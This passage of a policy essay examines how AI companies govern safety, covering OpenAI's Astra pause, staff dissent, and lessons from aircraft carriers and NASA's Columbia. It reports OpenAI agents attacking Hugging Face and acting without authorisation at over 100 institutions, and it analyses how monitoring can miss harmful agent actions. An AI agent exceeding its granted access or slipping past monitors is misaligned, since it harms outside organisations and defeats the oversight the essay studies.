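Coxon's posts were part of a wider revolt. More than 1,000 people, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, backed a petition for "pacing the frontier", and researchers at several companies publicly criticised their employers. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had attacked. Staff also said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting a transparency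 bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. Researchers at Anthropic complicated its attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

OpenAI instead attributed its change of position to how quickly its own technology was advancing. People close to the companies told Curi that executives were adapting to a political backlash that made some regulation seem inevitable. So it's hard to know how much the researchers achieved. The successes they claimed concerned donations and legislation, and none involved stopping or delaying a model.

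On 1 October OpenAI said it had fired three researchers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks. Balesni had put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

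OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust essential to its work. It told CBS News that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The Journal's sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

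If that is accurate, OpenAI may simply have enforced a reasonable rule. A company whose models can break into computer systems needs to control what leaves the company, and a breach can do harm even when the person responsible means well. OpenAI had also tolerated the researchers' public criticism for weeks before it acted on the alleged disclosure. But a colleague who found a danger and distrusted the internal channels might now hesitate to show it to an independent evaluator. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report such a danger to the authorities, but that doesn't cover reporting it to a private evaluation group. OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether it dismissed the researchers for carelessness, dissent or both.

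Belief in AI risk may be most dangerous to a company's controls when staff are deciding whether to keep sensitive findings confidential. Someone who thinks everyone's life is at stake can easily decide that a confidentiality rule doesn't apply, and may occasionally be right. A formal route for showing such findings to approved outsiders would make that choice less common.

By late November the disagreement had spread well beyond the people who posted about it. The Axios investigation found that ordinary researchers and executives were divided over how fast to go, and that some experts were convinced the companies should pause training for now. OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to some models but kept developing more powerful ones.

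### A written threshold that stopped work

The clearest recent case of a company stopping work for safety involved a written rule. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways to reach that threshold. A model must be able either to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected real systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a broad goal.

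OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security standards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) confirmed that the company's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

A broader pause followed. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI described great cost and delay to its research, and estimated that monitoring now added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

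The threshold fully explains only the first pause. OpenAI attributed the later measures to the Hugging Face attack as well as to Astra, and wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework. Some of the slowdown therefore came from judgement, and perhaps from embarrassment. The company also stood to gain from looking careful. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that analysts suspected both companies of positioning themselves as cautious leaders before listing their shares. When asked about this, an OpenAI spokesperson mentioned the training pause.

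The rule also depended on the people applying it. The tests had shown only that OpenAI couldn't be sure Astra was under the threshold, and a company in a hurry could have asked for another month of testing while work continued. The threshold was stricter than it might have been because evaluators wanted to find the danger and leaders were willing to treat doubt as a reason to stop. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and described the safeguards it would need for release. As the framework intended, the rule delayed Astra without keeping it off the market.

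### Who stops a company from rewriting its rules?

Supporters of formal controls can point to Astra, but those who would rely on staff belief can reply that a company that writes its own threshold, as Anthropic does, can also change it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, four of them in the four and a half months after version 3.0. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes every few weeks, and many of the edits may be improvements, but it means that a commitment lasts only as long as the people in charge want to keep it.

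Staff who care about a rule are most likely to notice when someone weakens it, and because researchers are scarce, they can raise objections that executives have to take seriously. A written rule gives staff something specific to defend. It is much easier to object that the company has deleted its promise to pause than that it seems less cautious than last year. Anthropic publishes old versions of its policy, some with the changes marked, so outsiders can compare them too.

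Anthropic, which has perhaps the strongest tradition of belief in AI risk of any company, gave up an unconditional promise to pause in its revision, for reasons a sincere believer could accept. For such a promise to last, someone who doesn't share those reasons, such as a regulator or an independent board committee, would have to approve any changes to it. California now allows fines for breaking a published framework, but these don't stop a company from publishing a weaker one first.

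## Does a culture-centred approach suit AI research organisations?

David Robinson, a member of OpenAI's safety staff, wrote in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026 that the company's "culture is broken". His essay explained why he was leaving and appeared two days after OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers. Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company and had written the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

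Robinson objected to how OpenAI learns, which is to release a product, look for problems and then improve its safeguards. He thought this trial and error was bound to cause occasional failures, and that the failures were growing as models became more capable. One of his examples was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He had never met an OpenAI colleague with experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe, or helping the financial system grow without collapsing.

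He didn't blame his colleagues, whom he described as clever and hard-working but too busy "sprinting" to consider large changes. He thought the debate had to go beyond rules and laws to the culture inside the companies. But he also concluded that stronger incentives for safety had to come from outside the companies, which is a partly formal remedy for a cultural problem. William Dudley had proposed the same combination of cultural change and outside incentives for banks.

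The essay is one person's account, and people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff. Robinson also acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, though he wrote that he alone decided to speak out. But the complaint isn't new. When Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024).

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was tightening security in its research and testing environments, training models to complete tasks responsibly, working more with outside evaluators, and improving real-time monitoring. He added that OpenAI pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. These measures are mostly technical or formal, and none deals with the pace of work or who OpenAI hires.

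OpenAI could fairly answer that what it does matters more than how its offices feel. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had shelved a launch of Astra that same week after the model failed the company's own safety tests. A company with no regard for safety would probably have launched it.

Robinson wrote that AI companies don't know how to take this much care, "but other people do". That is true of planning and backup systems but less true of AI models, because nobody in any industry knows how to check reliably whether a model shares its developers' aims. Robinson called the existing measures coarse. How much AI companies could borrow from nuclear plants and airports depends on why those organisations have so few accidents, which researchers have disputed for forty years.

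### How aircraft carriers avoid accidents

In the 1980s Karlene Roberts and her colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, including US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Management scholars then usually assumed that organisations learn by trial and error. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, researchers became curious about groups that couldn't learn this way because they might not survive their first error.

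According to high-reliability theory, an organisation with the right design and management can make up for human error. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the main conditions for this. Such an organisation has several independent ways of communicating and deciding, and lets the people closest to a danger respond to it. It recruits people who will maintain a strong safety culture, trains them continuously, studies near misses, and rehearses failures that haven't happened yet.

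Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the culture as five habits. Staff treat a small fault as a possible sign of a large one, distrust simple explanations, and pay close attention to front-line work. They also prepare to recover from errors they failed to prevent, and let whoever knows most about a problem decide how to handle it, regardless of rank.

A seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson once reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day the seaman received a commendation at a formal ceremony.

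An aircraft carrier also has ranks, checklists, constant drills and inspections, so the example doesn't show that culture can replace structure. Crews change how they share authority as the pace of work changes, which SINTEF's *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations* calls "spontaneous reconfiguration", but they have practised the change many times. The early researchers also mostly chose organisations because of their good records, and didn't look for others that had the same habits but still suffered accidents.

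### Perrow and Sagan's objection

The sociologist Charles Perrow reached a gloomier conclusion in 1984, after studying the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the control system had signalled it to close. The operators therefore misunderstood what was happening and made the accident worse.

Perrow's normal accident theory is about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways nobody expected. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next before anyone can work out what is wrong. Perrow argued that a system with both features will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff are.

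He also thought the two features made contradictory demands on managers. Surprises require people on the spot to use their judgement, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow a fixed plan at once. Weick argued that a strong culture can meet both demands, because people who have learned to think the same way can act alone and still act consistently.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of close calls in a history that had looked like a success for high reliability because there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. He also found evidence that the organisations involved had often explained the close calls away rather than learned from them. Sagan warned, too, that extra safety devices can cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate added as a precaution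 broke loose and blocked the coolant, causing some of the fuel to melt.

Accident records can't easily settle the dispute, because Perrow didn't specify how long an accident would take to happen. By 2003 the US Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, but that record is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about one accident every 1,800 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have an accident about every 18 years.

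Engineers have criticised both theories. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues objected to ambiguous concepts and to the confusion of reliability with safety in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2015). An AI agent that completes every task it receives is perfectly reliable, but that reliability may make it unsafe if the easiest way to complete a task is to break into someone else's computer. Three of the same researchers had argued in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that the findings about high reliability have limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

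AI development is complex in Perrow's sense, but it is tightly coupled only in places. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks without danger, whereas a reactor's fuel still needs cooling after a shutdown. But an agent with internet access can do harm within seconds, and a company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them. This suggests that developers could avoid some of the accidents Perrow describes by keeping the process slow enough to interrupt.

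### Which conditions does an AI company meet?

Repetition is the condition that AI companies most obviously fail to meet. An aircraft carrier's crew lands planes on the same deck thousands of times and knows in detail what can go wrong. Each new frontier model is the first of its kind, and its developers discover much of what it can do only after training it.

AI research organisations partly meet some of the other conditions. Leading developers have several layers of protection, including tests before release, monitoring and outside evaluators. But layers help only if they fail for different reasons. If two checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions independently, only 1% get past both. If a company uses one model to monitor another and both have the same blind spot, up to 10% could get through.

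OpenAI's 30-minute rule for unexplained alerts gives front-line staff some of the authority that aircraft carrier crews have. AI companies also have many near misses to learn from, and have survived all of them so far. The best argument for trial and error is that a company can find and fix a fault while models are fairly weak, before the same fault would be disastrous. This works only if the fault appears early enough and in a mild enough form.

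Aircraft carriers and AI companies differ more in their incentives. In peacetime a carrier loses little by calling off a landing, but an AI company that delays a launch may lose customers to a competitor.

David Manheim, a researcher who works on AI risk and policy, argued in a preprint that AI needs a safety culture but won't get one by default. Audits and standards can help people who care about safety, but they become box-ticking when people don't. AI companies inherited their habits from universities, where few researchers worry about harm from their work, and from start-ups, which prize speed. They also don't hire people for their interest in safety culture.

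Manheim also pointed out that people pay more attention to risks that they encounter regularly or that could harm them personally. Most AI risks are rare, lie in the future, or fall mainly on others. In other industries, routines such as checklists and drills help maintain a safety culture, but they deal with dangers that people already understand. He suggested that AI companies could partly replace these routines with audits, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and systematic attempts to predict future risks.

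One of his obstacles was that people in AI don't agree about the risks. That now seems less serious at the leading companies, where some senior researchers put the chance of human extinction above 10%. But people can believe in a danger without knowing how to run a hazardous operation. A researcher who fears extinction might still give an agent more network access than it needs because an experiment is late.

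### How NASA lost Columbia

NASA in 2003 is probably the closest parallel to an AI company, because it had talented engineers, a famous mission and a great deal to lose from an accident. On 16 January, 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched, a large piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

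Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and they had always returned, so managers had come to regard the strikes as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, a team of engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The computer model they used instead was designed for debris about 400 times smaller than the foam. Other engineers wrote worried emails that never reached the managers in charge of the mission, and the safety staff at the key meetings said very little.

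The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a "broken safety culture" at NASA, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The board considered three responses: reforming NASA's policies and management practices, grounding the shuttle, or changing the structure that controlled the shuttle's technology. It thought that policy and management reforms would help only to a limited extent and that changing the structure was the most likely to succeed.

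One of its main recommendations was therefore an independent technical authority. According to the text published by Spaceflight Now, this body alone would grant waivers of technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

The board had good reason to take the power to grant waivers away from the shuttle programme. Board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." NASA's list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew, and 3,233 of these had waivers. More than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The programme also paid for the safety staff who were supposed to check it.

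The board still considered culture necessary alongside the new authority. Its summary, also published by Spaceflight Now, called for an organisation that learns as well as for independent engineers and safety staff. But the board had no confidence that renewed vigilance alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. People are careful for a while after an accident, and a separate budget is meant to remain in place once the fear fades.

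NASA flew the shuttle 22 more times without losing another crew before retiring it in 2011. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights was about two in three. NASA also changed the fuel tank, so any improvement can't be attributed to the reorganisation alone.

An AI company could make NASA's mistake by treating a series of harmless releases as proof that the next will be harmless. An independent authority could ask for better evidence, but it would have fewer standards to enforce than NASA's. The shuttle had thousands of written technical standards, so people could at least see when one was waived. Nobody has comparable standards for how a model should work internally. Thresholds such as OpenAI's Critical level for hacking are a start, and on Turcotte's principle the people who want to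 launch the model shouldn't decide whether it has crossed them. OpenAI's reply to Robinson said that "we" pause or hold back models, but didn't specify who makes that decision.

In *Unsafe at any AUC* (July 2026), Joshua Kroll and his co-authors draw on the loss of another shuttle, Challenger, and other disasters to advise AI developers. They regard culture as a condition for safety work, but someone still has to do that work, which includes analysing hazards and tracking who is responsible for each requirement. They recommend senior posts for safety staff and incentives for "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what is wrong. They count constant rush as a hazard, much as Robinson did.

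Kroll and his co-authors think that talk of existential risk from AI distracts from the dangers of real systems. But they agree with Robinson about learning from older industries, so a company can take that advice without first settling the argument about extinction.

### Four features that could favour either approach

Nobody has compared AI companies' cultures with their safety records, so any judgement about which approach suits them is an inference from other industries and a few incidents.

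When an organisation's goals change monthly, a culture-centred approach probably works better than fixed rules, but only for some decisions. A list of 40 tests that every model must pass may be out of date by the next model, and staff who understand the purpose of the tests will notice sooner than the people who maintain the list. Rules about who must agree to a launch don't go out of date in the same way, so companies could keep those fixed and leave the choice of tests largely to their evaluators.

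When a hazard is found by accident, culture matters more than structure at first. Someone has to notice an odd line in a log, decide to spend an afternoon investigating it, and report it without fear of looking foolish. No procedure can specify every oddity in advance. Once someone has reported the hazard, structure matters more. NASA's engineers noticed the foam strike on Columbia and worried about it, but they had no authority to get pictures of the shuttle's wing, so their concern achieved nothing.

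Having **few settled procedures** makes a culture-centred approach harder to sustain, even though people then have to rely on judgement. On carriers and at nuclear plants, settled procedures help sustain the culture. A new sailor learns what the crew cares about by doing the same drill fifty times. Without procedures, an AI company has less to teach new staff and auditors have less to check, so both the culture-centred and structural approaches suffer. The company could begin by practising the few events that do recur, such as giving an agent access to the internet or preparing a launch.

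The people best able to judge whether a new model is dangerous are often the people who built it. A separate risk department, as in the three lines model, may know too little to challenge them. This is a reason to rely on the researchers' own norms. However, NASA's safety staff had the same problem, since they often had to argue against a programme that had more information and more analysts, and the Columbia board recommended giving independent engineers their own money and authority rather than trusting the programme more.

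On balance this feature seems to favour structure, as long as the second line includes people who could have built the model. Companies might rotate researchers through the second line, as some banks do with their business and control staff. The airline in the LSE study employed former pilots in its safety department for similar reasons.

### Work that AI agents do

AI agents do a growing share of the work at these companies, and this probably favours structure more clearly than any other feature. People learn norms by watching what happens to their colleagues, and they follow those norms partly because they want promotion or fear embarrassment. An agent has no career, and it won't learn from seeing a colleague commended.

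Agents also work too fast for people to watch everything they do. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, five of which are harmful. Staff who read a random 1% of the records have about a 5% chance of seeing at least one harmful action. If a more conscientious team reads 3%, the chance rises to about 14%. A technical block on that kind of action would stop all five, provided someone had anticipated it.

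Developers can try to give agents something like norms through training, which seems to be what OpenAI meant by teaching models to complete tasks responsibly. Staff culture may still have a large effect on this training. If researchers reward an agent for finishing a task regardless of how it does so, they repeat UBS's mistake of rewarding a trader for a profitable breach. A team that cares about how agents get their results is more likely to notice this mistake before training starts. But developers can't be sure what the agent has learned, so they would still need to limit what it can do.

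By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 institutions about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The News International. Bot Mutiny reported that the company was also searching 50 petabytes of records for further cases, at a cost of over $500,000 a day. Tighter limits on what the agents could access would probably have cost less than checking afterwards.
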